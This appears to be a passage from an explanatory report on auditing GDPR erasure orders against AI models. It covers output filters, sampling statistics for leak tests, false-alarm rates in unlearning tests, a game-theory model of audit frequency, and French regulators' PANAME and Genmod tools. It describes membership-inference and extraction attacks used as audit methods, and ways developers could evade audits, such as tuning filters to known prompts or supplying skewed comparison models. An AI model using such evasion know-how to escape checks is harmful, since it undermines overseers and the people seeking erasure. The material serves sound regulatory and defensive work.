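Neither complaint has led to a published decision. Austria passed the birth-date case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The last step listed in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* is the case reaching a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025. Holmen's case also went to Ireland, and Jansen reported in October 2026 that the Commission was still handling it. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian fine that a Rome court annulled in March 2026 had been Europe's only final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. So developers still don't know whether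 an authority would accept a filter as an answer to an erasure request.

### How to audit a filter

Anyone who can chat with the model can run a basic test. The auditor writes questions whose answers might disclose Hanneke's data. Some should name her, some should describe her without naming her, and some should quote the opening of her post. The auditor then rewords and translates each question, because a filter that works in English may fail in Dutch. The CNIL recommends that developers keep a list of carefully selected prompts for this purpose, and says developers may ask the person concerned for prompts that seem to reveal their data. Hanneke could supply the exact wording of her post.

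The auditor also has to repeat each question, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Suppose Hanneke's name appears in 1% of the answers to a question about rowing injuries. The chance that *n* answers all leave it out is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the name at least once, the auditor needs 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 answers. If her name appears in none of them, the auditor can be fairly confident that the model names her in fewer than 1% of its answers to that question. The rate could still be one in 1,000, in which case a test of 299 answers would miss her name 74% of the time.

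The calculation assumes that the 299 answers are independent. The auditor should start a new chat every time, switch off any memory of earlier chats, and make sure the service isn't returning a stored answer. Otherwise, all 299 could be copies of a single answer.

Those 299 answers also cover only one question. Twenty questions in five wordings and four languages make 400 prompts, which at 299 answers each comes to 119,600 answers. Software can collect these and search them for her name, though someone may have to read the doubtful ones. Running each prompt once would require only 400 answers but would be far less informative. If only one of the 400 prompts produces her name, and does so in 1% of its answers, running each prompt once has a 1% chance of finding it.

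BVDW also favours measuring the probability of extraction over a given number of queries instead of giving a simple yes or no. This common ground is useful because an authority could ask BVDW's members for those figures.

A clean result shows that the filter works only if the model would have disclosed something without it, so the developer should run the same prompts with the filter off. If 30 answers in 1,000 reveal her slipped disc without the filter and none do with it, the filter works on those prompts.

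To check for overblocking, the auditor should ask about other women called Hanneke Vos and about a few invented people. If the chatbot says it knows nothing about an invented woman but stops mid-answer at Hanneke's name, anyone can tell that she is on a blocklist.

The auditor should test every way of accessing the model, including the API. Each test should be repeated with web search and any retrieval index switched off, because a connected source can hide what the model would have answered on its own.

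The results are valid only until the developer changes the model, the filter or a connected source. OpenAI unblocked the name David Mayer within about a week of the first public reports, so an audit from the previous month would have been out of date. An authority could require the developer to rerun the prompts after each update, but it should keep some of them secret so that the developer can't adjust the filter to pass. D64 (2025), a German civil society group, also wants large providers to be required to run bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding weaknesses and might well turn up prompts that no auditor had thought of. D64 would put the full burden of proof on providers to show that the model itself resists extraction, which a filter can't prove.

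### Where a filter cannot work

A filter is useless once the developer has released the model's weights (its parameters), because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer without the filter. Cooper and colleagues extracted books from models released this way, and a filter on Meta's own chatbot would not have prevented it.

The developer could train the model to refuse questions about Hanneke before releasing it, since the refusal would then be part of the weights. But people who download the model can train it further, which can bring back content it had stopped producing.

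Publishing a corrected version helps only those who switch to it. The CNIL's 2024 draft suggested that developers could require customers by contract to use a regularly updated version. That could work for the online shop, which is a known customer with a contract. It is much less promising for people who downloaded the model, because the developer may not know who they are.

Filters can also fail on a model that never leaves the developer's servers. Suppose an insurer uses such a model to score applicants from 1 to 10, and the model's association between Hanneke's name and back trouble lowers her score. The output is "4", which contains no personal detail for a filter to catch. The developer's staff may also be able to use the model without the filter, and so could anyone who stole the weights.

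The CNIL's draft recommended that developers wait a reasonable time between assembling a training set and training on it, so that people can object first. If the developer plans to release the weights, that wait may be Hanneke's only chance to keep her post out of every copy.

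## How should an audit of a model erasure order be designed?

Suppose a data protection authority sides with Hanneke Vos and orders the developer to "erase Ms Vos's personal data from the model". The developer deletes her forum post from its training files, adds her name to a blocklist and reports that it has complied. The authority would struggle to prove that it hadn't, because the order never defined "the model" or what would count as erasing data from it. Google and the Swedish authority similarly disputed whether an order about a forum thread covered the thread's second page.

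### Start with the wording

A better order lists every place where the data or its influence could remain, and gives each its own pass criterion.

| What the order covers | Pass criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | No training file contains the post or a listed copy, and a restored backup can't bring it back | The auditor's own search of the files; a trial restore |
| Model | The developer retrained without the listed texts, or used a method that meets a stated limit on ε | Training records; a rerun of sampled steps; statistical tests with agreed error rates |
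| Fine-tuned versions | The developer has replaced, corrected or destroyed every version on a dated list | Hashes of model files; deployment logs; a test of each version still in use |
| Retrieval indexes | No passage about her remains, nor the numbers that encode it | A direct search; the same questions with the index on and off |
| Outputs | Disclosures stay below a stated rate for an agreed set of prompts | Repeated answers through the chatbot and the API, including some secret prompts |
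| Recipients | Every known recipient has received notice and replied | Copies of the notices and replies; spot checks at a few recipients |

An auditor can check the source data, the retrieval indexes and the notices to recipients with the methods authorities already use for ordinary deletion. A good result in one row shouldn't make up for a bad one in another. A developer that has left Hanneke's post in a training file has broken the order, even if the chatbot never mentions her.

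The authority should attach to the order a list of the texts to remove, including the copies it knows about, and name the model versions in use on a given date. It should also require the auditor, before the developer deletes anything, to take a sealed copy of the listed texts for later testing, record the current model's scores on them, and hash the model files. The auditor destroys the sealed copy when the audit closes.

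### When most alarms are false

The "model" row is the hard one because it relies partly on statistical tests. Suppose a developer says it has honoured 10,000 requests but ignored 1% of them, and an authority checks all 10,000 using a test with 20% power and a 5% false positive rate. These figures are illustrative, though some real tests on language models do worse.

The test flags 20 of the 100 ignored requests and 495 of the 9,900 honoured ones, so only 20 of its 515 alarms (3.9%) are true. That share depends heavily on how common failures are. If the developer had ignored 27% of the requests, the share of services that failed Rupp and colleagues' deletion test, about 60% of the alarms would be true.

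Running more tests on each model can make the auditor more likely to accuse a compliant developer. Suppose the auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, and counts any failure as non-compliance. A developer that has fully complied has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of passing them all, so the auditor wrongly accuses it 64% of the time.

The auditor can do much better with the same 20 tests by combining their results differently. In this table, the scores form bell curves of equal width, and a developer that left traces has a 20% chance of failing each test at the 5% threshold.

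| Rule | Compliant developer accused | Developer with traces caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure, with a 5% false positive rate per test | 64% | 99% |
| Any failure, with a 0.25% false positive rate per test | 5% | 37% |
| At least four failures, with a 5% rate per test | 1.6% | 59% |
| One verdict from the average of all 20 scores | 1% | 90% |

A stricter threshold protects compliant developers but misses most noncompliant ones. Averaging the scores works best because it combines 20 weak signals, whereas the any-failure rule uses only the worst score.

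These figures hold only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Twenty tests on one model probably don't, since a quirk that raises one score may raise them all. If the tests always agreed, 20 of them would provide no more evidence than one.

The auditor can also pool scores from different people. Pooling helps most when the erasure method fails for everybody, because 20 requests would then be enough to reach the 90% in the table. It helps much less when the method works but the developer's staff occasionally lose a request. If 1% of 10,000 requests are ignored, the average score changes so little that a pooled test at the 5% threshold has only a 20% chance of detecting the problem, the same chance the original test had of detecting a single ignored request.

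For lost requests, the best use of a weak test is to decide which files to open first. The 515 flagged requests contain about 20 ignored ones, whereas 515 picked at random would contain about five. The follow-up should use a different kind of evidence, such as the deletion tickets and the list of texts used in retraining. Suppose an inspector who reads these records recognises 90% of the ignored requests and wrongly classes one honoured request in 1,000 as ignored. Among the 515 flagged requests, the inspector would correctly identify about 18 ignored ones and make, on average, 0.5 false findings. Repeating the weak test on the same requests would flag 29 of them, of which only four would have been ignored, even if the second round of errors were independent of the first.

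The other 80 ignored requests were never flagged. The inspector would have to open about 350 unflagged files at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

### How many tests should an authority run?

A developer that knows an audit is coming may do just enough to pass. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which the developer chooses how thoroughly to unlearn and the authority chooses how many tests to run, without either seeing the other's choice.

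The developer's choice is ε, the limit on how far the unlearned model may differ from one made without the data. An infinite ε means ignoring the requests. Thorough unlearning costs accuracy, and the loss is

Gη² / ε

where η is the share of the training data that people want removed and G is a constant for the model. Halving ε doubles the loss. Doubling the share of deleted data quadruples it.

The authority runs m tests at a cost of c each, and any failed test counts as non-compliance. The developer then pays a fine p and has to unlearn again to a stricter standard. In the main analysis, the chance of catching the developer is

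1 − e^(−mε)

so both more tests and sloppier unlearning make a finding more likely. The authority wants fine revenue, low testing costs and a low ε, and the model gives a weight to the money and another to the ε.

Because the authority chooses the number of tests in secret, it can't influence the developer by running more. It should therefore maximise fines minus costs, which means running ln(pε/c)/ε tests, or none if ε is below c/p. With a fine p of 20 and a cost c of 1 per test, the number of tests peaks at about 7.4 when ε is 0.136, and the authority catches the developer 63% of the time. If ε is 1, three tests are enough to catch the developer 95% of the time.

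This explains why inspections can fall as deletion requests rise, the paper's most surprising result. When people request more deletions, unlearning reduces the model's accuracy more, so the developer chooses a higher ε. Each test is then more likely to expose the developer, and past a certain point the authority saves money by running fewer tests. This happens only when fines are high; when they are low, the authority keeps adding tests as requests grow.

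In this model, inspections fall because the unlearning has got worse, so fewer inspections don't indicate better compliance. The fall is also small. With a fine of 20, the paper's equilibrium equations give 7.4 tests at the peak and about 7.1 when a quarter of the training data must be removed.

Lin and colleagues see the same pattern in China, which has steep fines and told companies in 2025 to audit less often, while the Netherlands and Sweden have increased audits as requests grew. China and the EU differ in so many other ways that I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

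### Announcing the audit policy

The second main result is that an authority does better if it announces the number of tests in advance. It could always announce the number it would have chosen in secret, and the developer would respond exactly as before, so announcing can't leave the authority worse off. Usually a different number works better, because the developer now responds to the announced number.

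"Better" here refers to the authority's payoff, which includes the fines. If the authority puts enough weight on money relative to compliance, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the developer unlearns less thoroughly. For a fine of 20, 2% of the data deleted, and the paper's equal weights for money and compliance, the equations give about six tests if they are secret and fewer than three if they are announced. Announcing the tests raises ε from 0.08 to 0.12, which means less thorough unlearning, and cuts the chance of catching the developer from 40% to 27%. The authority and the developer both get higher payoffs in the model, but the people who asked for erasure are worse off.

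An authority that cared mostly about compliance would do the reverse and promise more tests in the announcement. That priority seems closer to a data protection authority's purpose. The authority would announce only the amount of testing, and could still keep the prompts and the sampled requests secret.

The simulations use a small model that recognises handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 training images. Lin and colleagues set G at 2,000 so that the formula's loss stays above the loss they measured. They found that:

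- higher fines lowered ε sharply at first, but made little further difference above a fine of about 2;
- inspections began to fall once the deleted share passed 4.5% with a fine of 20, or 3.7% with a fine of 30;
- announced audits raised the authority's payoff by up to 2,549% and the developer's by up to 75%, compared with an authority that ignores how developers react;
- compared with secret audits, announced ones raised the authority's payoff by up to 563% and the developer's by up to 41%.

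The payoff gains are maximums, and the advantage over the simpler authority was largest when deletion requests covered no more than about 2% of the data. A percentage gain can also look very large when the starting payoff is close to zero.

### Where the game departs from a real audit

The main analysis assumes there are no false alarms, so it doesn't show the problem with the any-failure rule described earlier. A more general version of the formula includes false alarms. With a 5% false positive rate and 20 tests, it gives a developer that has unlearned perfectly the same 64% chance of a fine. Lin and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold in the general version. But those conclusions concern the payoffs of the authority and the developer, and in this game the authority keeps the fines it imposes by mistake. If the fine is 20 and a test costs 1, a single test with a 5% false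 positive rate brings in enough in fines, on average, to cover its cost, even when the developer has done nothing wrong.

The authority in Lin and colleagues' game also has a test that cannot exist. They assume it has the most powerful test that the definition of certified unlearning allows, but that definition sets two limits on a test's power, and their formula uses only one. At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 5%, the formula gives a power of 65%, but the other limit caps it at 13.6%. In the simulations, the false positive rate is about 1%. For an ε of 0.13, the formula then gives each test about a 13% chance of catching the developer, when no test could have more than about a 1.1% chance. A real authority would need many more tests than the game suggests, or would have to tolerate many more false alarms.

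The loss function is the weakest part of the game for large language models. It comes from a theoretical upper limit on the error of convex models, and it becomes infinite as ε approaches zero. Yet a developer that retrains without Hanneke's post reaches ε = 0 and loses almost no accuracy. Retraining does take computing time, which the game leaves out on the assumption that full retraining is infeasible for large models. A developer must therefore often weigh compliance against the cost of computing, and an authority trying to predict its behaviour should ask about that cost.

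The scale is also wrong for Hanneke, because inspections begin to fall only when people want around 4% of the training data removed. That could happen to a shop with a small model of its customers, but is hard to imagine for a model trained on billions of web pages.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on one model may make correlated errors, so extra tests may add less than the formula assumes. An authority can still learn from the paper to expect developers to respond to the audit policy, and to decide in advance how much weight to give revenue from fines. But it has to base the number of tests on measured error rates.

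### PANAME and the EDPB's checklist

Until recently, an authority that wanted to run such tests had to assemble them from academic code. France's CNIL launched PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) in June 2025 to change this. Its partners are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) describes existing methods as scattered, unstandardised and rarely ready for industrial use. It assigns most of the programming to PEReN and the legal work to the CNIL.

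The partners published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, according to Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026). PANAME is an open-source library that takes an auditor through five steps: connecting to a model, setting up the data, running the attacks, calculating risk measures and writing a report. About thirty volunteer companies tried it before release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The attacks include membership inference, reconstruction of training data, and attribute inference, in which the tester uses what they already know about a person to try to work out a missing detail.

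PANAME is meant to help establish whether the GDPR applies to a model. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) says this depends on whether anyone's personal data can realistically be extracted. An erasure audit concerns one person's data, and none of the five steps involves a list of texts to remove or a comparison with a model retrained without them.

An auditor could still adapt the library by giving it Hanneke's post and similar posts that the developer never used, running the membership test on the model before and after the removal, and keeping both reports. The auditor would have to supply the comparison models and choose the thresholds. The partners warn that a clean result can't rule out leaks. They plan a scientific challenge and a workshop in early 2027.

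CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the call for those volunteers, warned that the tests can count as processing personal data, since they may extract real people's details from a model. Participants needed a legal basis, a secure environment and a record of what they did, and they had to ensure that nobody used the results to make a decision about an individual. That last condition was sensible for a trial, but it means the trial can't have shown whether the tests are good enough to settle a request like Hanneke's.

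CNIL's *La boîte à outils & prototypes* (2026) lists a 2017 tool that the regulator built to verify that a delisting had taken effect, which is much easier to check than erasure from a trained model.

The EDPB's contribution is older and consists of questions rather than software. Spain's authority proposed the project, and an outside expert, Gemma Galdon Clavell, completed it in February 2023, according to the EDPB's *AI Auditing*. The EDPB has not adopted the views in it. Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) concentrates on bias in systems that rank, classify or make decisions about people, and was written before most authorities had to deal with chatbots.

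Several of its questions are useful for erasure anyway:

- Does the developer keep a history of versions, with the training parameters of each?
- Has it signed the model's code so that an auditor can detect changes?
- Who receives personal data from the system?
- Has it set time limits for erasing stored data, and does it check them?
- Does it keep a sample of training data for audits, and has it considered the risk to the people in that sample?

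A developer could answer all of these questions well and still have Hanneke's post in its model. The erasure questions concern stored data, and the checklist's main testing stage covers bias. The checklist would help an auditor fill in most of the table's evidence column, but the only evidence it would provide about the model itself is documentation.

The checklist also dates from 2023, and none of the published projects in the EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2025* (2026) updates it. Those projects do include a guide to privacy risks in language models, and the EDPB ran a training course on AI auditing for authorities' staff in 2025. As of December 2026, authorities have a new library for testing for leaks and the 2023 checklist for inspecting documents, but neither was made to verify an erasure.

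### Who audits, and who pays

An erasure audit needs people who can interpret an order and people who can measure a false positive rate. Few of the outside experts on the EDPB's list for authorities are confirmed in both law and technology, so an authority should expect to hire a pair or a small team. At the latest count the list had 635 names, of whom 71% were confirmed as legal experts, 25% as technical experts and 4%, or 21 people, as both. It expired in February 2026, and the EDPB is recruiting for a new one.

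How much access the auditor gets matters more than their job title. The CNIL's form for volunteers asked how PANAME should reach their models, and the options illustrate the range:

- The auditor loads the model file directly. They can read its exact probabilities and hash the file, then check that the deployed chatbot uses the same one.
- The auditor sends questions through the company's internal interface. This is enough for many tests, but the company controls which model replies.
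- The company runs the questions itself and hands over the results. The auditor then has to trust it about the model, the settings and the numbers.

Precomputed results may be fine when a developer is checking its own work. When the developer has a reason to evade an order, the auditor should insist on direct access to the model, probably at the developer's premises so that the model doesn't leave the building. The auditor should choose the test texts only after the developer has committed to a model file.

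The form also included questions about whether companies could supply "shadow models", the comparison models that many membership tests need, and what would stop them. If the developer trains these models, the auditor should specify the training procedure and check a sample of the training steps, because a developer could make its real model appear free of the erased data by supplying comparison models with unusually high scores.

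An authority's own staff are the natural choice to conduct the audit, since they can't lose the developer as a client. If the authority hires a better-equipped private firm, it should choose the firm itself and limit what the firm may keep.

Nobody has settled who should pay for an audit. PANAME's volunteers tested their own models for free, which works for a trial but not for enforcement. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, while one funded by fines, as in Lin and colleagues' game, has a reason to accuse. The authority could avoid both problems by setting a fee in advance, charging it to the developer, and paying it to the auditor whatever the result. The fee should also cover the follow-up inspection, because an authority that can afford only the first round of tests will be tempted to act on the alarms without checking them.

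California will require independent audits of data brokers from 2028, which may show how well such audits work for ordinary records. A full audit of a large model for each individual request would cost far too much. An authority could instead audit the developer's erasure method once for each major model and then check a random sample of requests, much as it would check a shop's handling of deletion requests.

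### Following the copies

Hanneke's developer may have licensed its model to hundreds of companies, or released the weights for anyone to download. People who download a model often make new ones from it. According to the CNIL, they usually fine-tune it, merge it with other models by combining their parameters, or quantise it, which means storing the parameters with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. None of the resulting files will match the original's hash.

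The CNIL's tool Genmod, first released in November 2025, traces these families by showing the ancestors and descendants of open-weight models. CNIL's *AI* (2026) announced a faster version in August 2026 that searches a whole family tree in about 20 seconds on average and can update its data every week. The CNIL built Genmod partly so that someone who finds personal data in one model can look for related models that may also have kept it.

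This gives an auditor a list of models that may have kept Hanneke's post. The auditor has to test each one, because a descendant may have lost the trace of the post through later training or may still complete the post word for word. Testing many models makes false alarms a problem again. If a model has 200 descendants and none kept the post, a test with a 5% false positive rate will still flag about ten. An extraction test is a better choice here because it rarely gives false alarms on a long passage. It makes sense to begin with the most downloaded models, which Genmod lists first by default.

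An audit also needs to consider any earlier models from which the developer built its own. If another company had already trained one of those models on the forum, removing the post from the developer's training files and repeating the developer's training would not undo the earlier company's training on the forum. The authority might then have sent its order to the wrong company, or to only one of the companies that needed to receive it.

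Genmod relies on public information from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so it can't find copies on a company's private server and will probably miss a descendant whose maker didn't credit the original. To check licensed copies, the auditor should use the developer's contracts and delivery records, then ask a sample of customers which version they are running. The online shop would be in those records, and the auditor could check the hash of its chatbot's model in a few minutes. Someone who downloaded the weights anonymously two years ago would not be on any list, so the order should require the developer to report how many downloads it cannot trace.
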